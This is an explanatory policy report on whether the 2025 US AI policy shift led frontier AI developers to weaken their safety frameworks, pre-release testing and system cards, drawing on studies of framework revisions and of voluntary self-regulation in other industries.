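# Did the 2025 US policy turn cause frontier AI developers to loosen their safety practices?

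## The policy turn, the safety practices and the competing explanations

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. From 2023 onward, most of them adopted three safety practices. They published policies for handling catastrophic risks from their models, tested new models for dangerous abilities before release, and reported the results. No federal statute required these practices, but the Biden administration publicly asked for them and talked about introducing binding rules later.

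The 2025 policy turn began on 20 January, the day President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's main order on AI. Over the next six months, his administration rebuilt federal AI policy around American competitiveness. During the same year, several developers rewrote their safety policies, gave some models less testing time, and published some safety reports late or not at all. The policy turn may partly explain these changes, but the companies were also racing one another, some promises had already weakened during 2024, and the policies they revised were mostly first attempts.

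### Federal pressure at the end of 2024

The only binding federal duty came from Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand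 information from industry.

The Department of Commerce used this power once, in a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later the White House announced that the government had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024). In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the single survey with quarterly reporting (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven to answer any follow-up. Bullock (2024) explained in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that civil and criminal penalties would have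 backed the rule. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

Even the binding part of the order required little of developers. Until federal guidance on red-team tests existed, the order asked only for the results of tests a company had already run, so a company that had run none had nothing to report. It did not require developers to delay releases, and the information went to the government in confidence, so it had no direct effect on public safety reports. Few models came near the reporting threshold. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and computing clusters, though it expected that number to grow. Bullock found no fundamental objection in the comments that leading developers filed. Anthropic wanted to report twice a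 year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted the questions standardised and confined to national security.

Everything else was voluntary. Seven companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to internal and external red-teaming for risks including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and to publishing reports for all significant new public releases. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, and there was no penalty for breaking any of the promises.

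The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen organisations, including most of the leading American developers, promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, due in France in February 2025. Each company was to define the point at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below it, according to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories also made a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies could let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly.

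The testing agreements came last, on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said in its announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that it would receive access to major new models before and after their release and would suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include the other frontier developers.

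So at the end of 2024, the law required very little of a frontier developer. Most of the government's influence probably came from the prospect of future regulation. The White House had called the 2023 promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies had said they meant to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. A developer that took those statements seriously had reason to build up its testing and reporting before a law required it. If the policy turn loosened safety practices, it more likely did so by removing that expectation than by repealing one confidential survey.

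### The turn, January to July 2025

Trump's order of 20 January rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. He reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) that the AI order was one of them. Its revocation removed the reporting duty and put no AI policy in its place.

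On 23 January, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with this policy. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order gives companies no instructions about testing.

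Vice President JD Vance repeated the message abroad on 11 February, at the AI summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the audience, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*; his subject was "AI opportunity". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that he warned "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The speech changed no legal duty, but it signalled to company executives, some of whom were in the room, that the federal rules they had been expecting were unlikely to come soon.

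On 3 June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI's duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

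The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, had three pillars, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarised as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. The plan still included safety work. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability (research into how models work inside), evaluations and biosecurity among the priorities, and Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing frontier models for national security risks.

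### What survived

The government's voluntary testing of models continued after the policy turn. In his statement, Lutnick told CAISI to make agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces the testing process to the Biden administration.

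People interpreted the renaming in opposite ways at the time. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The center's list of duties partly supports both readings. In late 2025, a developer could still have federal experts test whether its model could help with bioweapons. But the center now focused on security threats and foreign rivals, and the government had stopped presenting such tests as a step toward regulation.

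| Federal or international measure | Binding at the end of 2024? | After 20 January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty in the 2023 executive order | Yes | Ended with the revocation |
| Quarterly reporting rule | No, only proposed | Never took effect |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Never formally withdrawn |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Still in place |
| Testing agreements, 2024 | No | Voluntary testing continued under CAISI |

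Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the revocation did not undo the White House commitments, so the companies remained bound by their own word to an administration that had left office. The Seoul promises never depended on Washington, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories in an update of 7 February 2025, more than two weeks after the revocation.

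The period without new obligations was also fairly short. Governments became involved again through rules in California and the European Union and, in June 2026, a voluntary federal review scheme.

### The three practices

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for catastrophic risks from its models and respond to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an early example. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make a biological weapon, Anthropic has to guard the model's weights more closely and add stronger barriers against misuse before releasing it. These frameworks are promises that the developer can revise.

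In pre-release testing, the developer's staff or outsiders evaluate a model's safety before the public can use it. In autumn 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Such testing takes time, so the number of days between testers' first access and the release date matters. If testing begins late, testers may find a danger only after the launch date is fixed.

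A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model's release, describing its safety tests and their results. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described what more than 50 outside experts had found when they probed the model for dangerous behaviour. The card is often the main evidence outsiders have that a model was tested at all, so when it is late or missing, they cannot tell whether the model was poorly tested or well tested but poorly documented.

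### Four explanations

The explanation under examination is that developers did some of their safety work to satisfy officials or forestall regulation, and did less once government pressure eased. If so, loosening should begin around the turn and mainly affect the practices the federal government had asked for. It should also ease or reverse where governments later impose requirements. The expected starting date is slightly uncertain because companies could see the change coming. Bullock had noted in October 2024 that the reporting rule was likely to last unless the next administration scrapped it, and Trump won the election a few weeks later.

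Commercial competition could lead developers to loosen their safety practices without any change in policy. A company that holds back a finished model for two more weeks of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and the loss grows as the leading models become more alike. If competition was the main cause, the cuts should follow rivals' releases more closely than events in Washington, and developers should first cut the practices that delay a launch.

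A third possibility is that the loosening was already under way in 2024. This is a claim about timing, so it doesn't explain what drove the earlier trend. It is still a strong test of the first explanation, because a company that was dropping promises while Biden was president cannot have been responding to the loss of his order. However, the policy turn might have sped up a trend that had already started.

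Another possible explanation is that companies revised their frameworks in the light of experience. The first frameworks came from people who had never operated one, and some of their requirements may have proved vague or pointless in use. The Seoul text allowed for such revisions. Honest revision should make some rules stricter as well as loosening others, and the company should be able to say what it learned. But a company acting from any other motive has every reason to give this explanation too.

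These accounts can all be partly true, and the first two overlap. A government that makes "dominance" its stated policy encourages companies to race, so the policy turn may have caused some of the competition in 2025. Other pressures came from rivals and investors and would have existed under any president.

To claim that the policy turn caused a change is to compare the actual 2025 with one in which the turn never happened. In that other 2025, Biden's order stays in force, the bureau perhaps finishes its rule, and the companies face the same rivals and the same technical progress. Nobody can observe whether OpenAI would still have rewritten its safety framework that April, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as what the company was doing before the turn and how developers under different pressures behaved after it.

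Confounders make that harder. These are third factors that affect both the supposed cause and the effect, or that arrive together with the cause, so that their influences are hard to separate. Fear of Chinese competition, for example, could push a government toward deregulation and a company toward faster releases without either having influenced the other. Other confounders coincided with the policy turn. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation. The Paris summit, where Vance spoke, came three weeks later and was also the deadline for the frameworks promised at Seoul. A burst of new and revised frameworks was therefore due that February whoever was president, and anyone who simply compared documents from before and after the inauguration would wrongly attribute all of it to the turn.

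### Promises and practice

A company's safety commitments and its practices can change independently. It can delete a commitment and keep testing as before, or leave its framework unchanged and give testers less time. The evidence on commitments is much better than the evidence on practices, because frameworks are public and dated, so anyone can compare versions. Usually only the company and the testers know how long the testers had with a model, and any public information comes from journalists, departing staff or system cards.

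The best systematic check of promises against practice covers the period just before the turn. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Companies had therefore not shown publicly that they were keeping many of their promises even while Biden was in office, and any decline in 2025 has to be measured from that level rather than from full compliance. The scores probably understate what the companies did, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document. The signatories had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reason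 not to describe how it protects its model weights.

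## How weaker government pressure could loosen safety work

The policy turn could have loosened safety work by leading companies to expect fewer laws, fewer questions from officials and less restraint from their rivals. Safety staff may also have lost influence over decisions.

### From policy to practice

Weaker government pressure could loosen safety work most simply by reducing the threat of future law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this threat as a contest between companies and consumers. Political action takes consumers time and money, so companies can prevent a law by restraining themselves enough that consumers no longer find it worth campaigning for one. If a new government makes laws harder to win, companies can prevent them with less restraint. A developer may also test before any law requires it, because a new law is cheaper to obey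 with a testing team already in place. Both motives weakened in January 2025, while testing cost as much as before.

Officials can also influence companies by scrutinizing them. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one possible reason companies voluntarily cut pollution is to attract less scrutiny and therefore fewer inspections. AI developers had a similar reason to keep their testing in order while the Commerce Department could demand the results. The revocation weakened that reason. But federal experts kept testing some models by agreement, so they might still notice a dangerous ability that a participating developer had missed.

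Inside a company, safety staff compete with product teams for computing power, engineers and time before launch. When a law looks likely, they can argue that the company will soon have to run safety tests anyway. Without that argument, they have to persuade executives that the risk itself justifies the delay. This change would be hard for outsiders to see and could take months, as people who kept losing such arguments left. It might also not happen. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the American chemical industry by King and Lenox, describes a school of thought in which voluntary standards gradually change the values and routines of the companies that adopt them. If that is right, developers could keep the habits they formed in 2023 and 2024 even after government pressure weakens.

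Finally, weaker government pressure could loosen safety work through competition between developers. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Each company therefore benefits from the others' care whether or not it takes any itself. A law solves this problem by binding everyone. In 2024, a developer that expected such a law could treat extra weeks of testing as a temporary disadvantage, but after the policy turn the disadvantage looked more permanent. Anthropic mentioned the political climate when it explained a later change to its policy.

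### Voluntary standards in other industries

Much of the evidence on these routes comes from American pollution control, where factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Researchers can use those reports to check whether companies that promised to pollute less did so.

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a leading example of an industry regulating itself without penalties. The chemical industry's trade association created the programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. Safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since the developer chooses the capability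 thresholds and usually judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

The study covered about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not help. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the programme.

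Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that stay out in ways that emissions data do not capture. To separate the effect of membership from these differences, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, relied partly on facts about a company's other plants. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. In an earlier version covering 2,735 plants, they found an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of their calculations. The size of the increase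 is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The nuclear industry ran a voluntary programme backed by a regulator. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the programme's success. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

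Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tried to measure the effect of the threat of regulation, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for it. They found that companies cut toxic releases faster where membership was higher. This fits their theory, but conservation groups can also organise boycotts, so some of the effect may be unrelated to the threat of regulation.

*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compares the threat of regulation with a voluntary programme in the same industry. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on wastewater from metal-finishing plants. Two years later it launched a voluntary programme with the industry's trade associations, offering free technical help to plants that accepted targets such as a 50% cut in water use. Of the 199 plants in the study, 65 joined. Between 1995 and 2003, average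 air emissions fell by 7% at the plants that joined and by 56% at the others, though a few very large polluters account for much of the gap.

After adjusting for other differences between plants, Brouhle and colleagues found that the programme brought little or no extra reduction in emissions over the whole period, although members did better than non-members in its later years. The threat of regulation was associated with significant reductions in both groups. Plants reacted to the original proposal and again when the EPA proposed stricter limits in 2001. But Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat partly by changes in the share of a plant's emissions that the rule might cover, so a plant that cut those emissions for some other reason would also appear to be responding to the threat.

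In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule after calculating that it would close half of the industry's job shops. The plants' later behavior would be useful evidence of how companies act when a threat of regulation disappears, but the study's data end that year.

A British case more closely resembles the 2025 policy turn. In 2009 many large food retailers and manufacturers reported that they had already met the government's 2010 salt targets, and the government set harder ones for 2012. A new coalition government then moved nutrition policy to a different department. In 2011 it introduced the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, a comparison of British and South African salt programmes, reports that British salt experts blamed the change of government for three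 years of slower progress.

In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) compared trends in salt intake before and after the deal began, then simulated the effects on health. They estimated that keeping the deal unchanged from 2019 to 2025 might lead to about 26,000 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer in England. This estimate depends on what would have happened to salt intake without the deal. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food and because salt helps preserve food. Food companies may have made the easy cuts first and then slowed down under any government. It is similarly difficult to know how AI developers' safety practices would have changed in 2025 without the policy turn.

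Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about voluntary programmes, with some researchers finding that they work quite well and others finding no effect or even harm. Brouhle and colleagues cite evidence that two EPA programmes, 33/50 and Green Lights, reduced participants' emissions. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement. They also found that organisations with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. If AI developers behave similarly, those with the weakest records in 2024 were the most likely to neglect their commitments in 2025.

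### How far the comparison holds

The legal threat to AI developers was vaguer than the one to metal finishers. The EPA had drafted limits on wastewater, whereas the Biden administration had proposed only a reporting rule and spoken of binding obligations to come. Losing a vague threat should matter less than losing a specific one. The Responsible Care studies also suggest a smaller effect, because if voluntary codes without penalties achieve little, the policy turn had less safety work to undo. Wang and colleagues found a patchy record on the White House commitments, which suggests that voluntary commitments in AI were partly ineffective too.

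The number of companies also matters, because in a group of hundreds each member can leave the work to others. King and Lenox note that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the group's reputation to do more than their share. A handful of frontier developers might sustain some safety work this way without government help. But they compete much harder than nuclear plant operators did, and no American regulator in early 2025 had comparable power to shut them down.

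AI safety is also harder to measure than pollution. King and Lenox warned that a common industry code can act as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. They could tell the companies apart only because the law required factories to report emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent public record of risk, so customers and campaigners have less information to use in replacing the pressure that government withdrew.

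Perhaps the biggest difference is who bears the harm. A factory's routine emissions mostly harm other people, but a serious accident also costs the company money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Similarly, a developer that fears a disaster with its own model has a reason to test it regardless of who is president. The Responsible Care studies above measured emissions, so they do not show that voluntary codes fail to prevent accidents.

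Most of this research concerns threats that appeared, grew or differed between places. Only the salt case involves a government stepping back. Companies may respond more slowly to a threat that disappears than to a new one, because they have already hired the staff and built the tests.

### A model of testing time

A simple model shows why shorter testing cannot by itself identify the cause. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose how many weeks, t, to test it before release. It picks the t that minimises its total cost:

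kt + (G + H)e^(−at)

Here k is the cost of one week's delay, G is the penalty the developer would expect from government if it released the model untested, and H is the loss it would expect to suffer if the model caused harm. The share of the risk that remains after t weeks of testing is e^(−at), where a is the rate at which testing reduces the risk.

One more week of testing costs k. It also reduces the expected loss, at a rate of a(G + H)e^(−at) per week, which is large at first and shrinks as testing goes on. The developer should stop when the two are equal, which gives:

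t = (1/a) ln(a(G + H)/k)

If a(G + H) is no bigger than k, testing never saves more than it costs, so the developer does none. For example, if a = 0.5, G = 60, H = 40 and k = 5, with costs in any unit, the best testing time is 2 × ln(10), or about 4.6 weeks.

| Scenario | Best testing time | Share of risk remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4.6 weeks | 10% |
| Government penalty G falls from 60 to 10 | 3.2 weeks | 20% |
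| Cost of delay k doubles to 10 | 3.2 weeks | 20% |
| Both of these changes | 1.8 weeks | 40% |
| Tests work twice as fast (a = 1) | 3.0 weeks | 5% |

If a developer cut testing from 4.6 weeks to 3.2, that fact alone would not show whether government had eased its pressure or rivals had sped up. Better tests would also shorten the process, and the model would then be safer at release than before.

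The effect of the policy turn depends heavily on how much of the developer's motive for testing came from government. With G at 60, government supplies more than half of that motive, which is probably an overestimate given how little federal law required. If G were 10 and H were 90, testing would again last 4.6 weeks at first, but removing the government penalty altogether would shorten it by only about a day and a half.

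The policy turn could affect several parts of the formula. A weaker legal threat and less scrutiny would each lower G. If safety staff lose influence, executives may underestimate H. If rivals no longer expect common rules and release their models sooner, k rises. A finding that competition shortened testing would therefore not rule out the policy turn as a contributing cause.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

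To judge whether weaker government pressure loosened safety work, it helps to know when practices changed, which developers changed them most, and whether the changes reversed once government pressure returned in 2026. A reversal required by law is weaker evidence, because a law that requires four weeks of testing should lead to four weeks of testing, whatever had shortened it before. A rule that binds every developer also eases competitive pressure, since rivals lose the same four weeks. It would be stronger evidence if developers restored practices before a rule took effect, or went beyond what it required.

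| Explanation | Timing | Differences between companies | When government pressure returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker government pressure | Loosening begins between the November 2024 election and the months after the revocation | Largest at developers that did the work mainly to satisfy officials, smaller where other governments still apply pressure | Practices recover, including some that the new rules do not strictly require |
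| Commercial competition | Loosening follows rivals' releases, whether before or after January 2025 | Largest at developers that are losing ground or face a rival's launch | Little recovery beyond the legal minimum, unless the rules also slow rivals down |
| A trend already under way in 2024 | Loosening begins before the election and does not speed up afterwards | The developers that loosened in 2024 continue to do so | Depends on what was driving the trend |
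| Revision in the light of experience | Changes follow rounds of testing, incidents or planned reviews | Largest at developers that have used their frameworks longest, with some rules becoming stricter | Developers do not voluntarily restore rules that proved pointless |

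## What changed in the text of safety frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most systematic comparison so far of successive safety frameworks, found that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. This does not establish that the policy turn caused the weakening, because there are few earlier revisions to compare. Only one American developer in Zhu's collection, Anthropic, had completed a revision before January 2025, and that revision also consisted mostly of weakenings.

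### How the study worked

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gathered every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had issued more than one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. They had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced the changes in twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment.

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may", and classified 710 of them by whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added the commitment. A change counted as material only if it altered one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what happens after a given test result. Rewording with the same force did not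 count. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but its 2026 version says at least every twelve, which counts as one weakening. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each change. Many accounts described a change only partly. When Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework, for example, it announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds. One threshold had previously referred to AI progress speeding up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the new text said only "from historical rates". The announcement didn't mention that the number had been removed. Zhu counts a partly described change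 like this as unidentified on a strict reading and identified on a lenient one.

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. The same model coded the full set three more times. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed with the existing codes, and had fresh copies of the model code those rows again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows.

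These two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The findings about direction are therefore more reliable than those about disclosure. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, and no other human coded the commitments independently.

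### Mostly weaker, and often unannounced

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share falls to 70% without the mixed cases, and it stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so the result does not depend on any single developer.

That finding depends on leaving out the 173 new commitments that developers added. In a recount of Zhu's figures that treats every addition as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48% of all changes. That treatment is probably too generous, since a new commitment can be as soft as "we may consider".

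Developers often failed to tell readers about these changes. In their accounts of the revisions, they did not identify 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. On the strict reading, weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%). Developers usually mentioned the general area of a weakening but were less likely to say that they had weakened anything. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new features.

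Developers gave no public explanation for most of these changes, which makes it harder for outsiders to test the claim that developers were learning from experience. This problem predates the policy turn. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog did not identify 56% of the changes on the strict reading.

The changes did not cluster around outside testing and public reporting, which the White House had requested. If weaker federal pressure was the main cause, they should have clustered there. Of 480 material changes, including additions, 20 concerned outsiders' involvement and 47 concerned disclosure, compared with 86 about internal governance and 69 about capability thresholds and other triggers. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because Zhu does not separate weakenings from strengthenings within each subject, and the original frameworks may have contained few promises about outsiders.

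### Before and after the turn

Zhu split the revisions at January 2026, when a California law took effect, and did not compare them before and after the policy turn. The table below shows that comparison, calculated for this report from the study's counts. It counts removed and relocated commitments as weakened.

| Revisions | Weakened | Strengthened | Share weakened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 (before the turn) | 47 | 10 | 82% |
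| Ten later revisions by US-owned developers | 172 | 63 | 73% |
| Anthropic's February 2026 revision alone | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| The other nine later revisions | 116 | 59 | 66% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 73% |

The rows for the twelve revisions add up to 307 changes, but Zhu reports 306 in the text. The difference comes from one Google DeepMind revision and changes none of these percentages by more than one percentage point.

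Anthropic is the only company with a revision on each side of the turn. Weakenings made up 82% of the changed commitments in its 2024 revision and 93% in its 2026 revision. As a share of all commitments in the older text, changed or not, they rose from 64% to 81%. The later revisions from all companies combined contain a smaller share of weakenings than the early one, the opposite of what a loosening effect would produce, but that fall comes entirely from companies with no earlier figure to compare.

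Neither comparison is strong evidence. The type of confidence interval that Zhu uses gives a range of 71% to 90% for the early share and 67% to 78% for the later one. The true uncertainty is greater, because changes within one revision come from the same people with the same aims. The shares also depend on how the changes are coded. In the fifty-unit sample, the share of weakenings was 77% and 78% under the two other models' codes and 85% under Zhu's, a difference almost as large as the gap between the early and later revisions. At Anthropic, reclassifying six of the 2026 weakenings as strengthenings would bring the share back to 83%.

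The early revision was also unusual because it was the first rewrite of the first framework, and a company may loosen more in its first revision, when it has just learned which rules it dislikes. OpenAI's first revision, in April 2025, had a similar balance, with 30 weakenings and two strengthenings. It replaced a text from December 2023, and Biden was president for 13 of the 16 months in between. A reader cannot tell from the two documents alone which changes OpenAI had decided on before Trump took office.

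Zhu lists three revisions from early 2025 but did not trace them. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February, two weeks after the revocation, and Anthropic made smaller revisions to its own in March and May. These would be better evidence of the turn's immediate effect than a document from 2026, because much else had happened by then.

Naver, which is based outside the United States, was not subject to Biden's order or its repeal, yet 73% of the changes to its framework were weakenings, the same share as in the later American revisions. This is slight evidence that some of the weakening had causes other than US policy, but Naver made only 15 changes and may have been following its American rivals.

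A count also treats all weakenings as equal. Microsoft's less frequent discussions and Meta's decision to stop promising to withhold certain dangerous models each count once. A revision with ten trivial weakenings can therefore look worse than one that drops a vital promise. The total also depends on how finely one divides a text into separate commitments, so judging the revisions requires looking at what the companies changed.

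### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%, so most developers had promised little by the standards of those industries. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new texts.

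Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 replaced several specific promises with general ones. The previous version listed what the company would draw on when monitoring a released model, including attempts at misuse and the results of further tests, while the new version referred only to "post-market monitoring". DeepMind had also promised to update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, but now said that it "may" update them if monitoring made this necessary. The revision replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw these matters with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also merged two thresholds for cyberattack abilities, which had included numerical benchmarks, into one definition.

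The most consequential change may be a new provision that lets Google DeepMind consider how much risk its model would add to the risk from competitors' models when it decides whether to deploy. This resembles a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had adopted one five months earlier, and Anthropic's framework also contained one.

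Stelling and colleagues warn that such provisions link companies' standards, so that when one developer lowers its safeguards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also cite a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. These provisions are direct evidence that developers considered competition when they wrote their frameworks. The policy turn may have added to that concern.

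Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, mostly tightened its safety framework. Zhu counted ten strengthenings, six weakenings and eleven additions. The framework now has a lower tier of thresholds for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, and "alert thresholds" that warn when a model is approaching a dangerous level. In its changelog, the company fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

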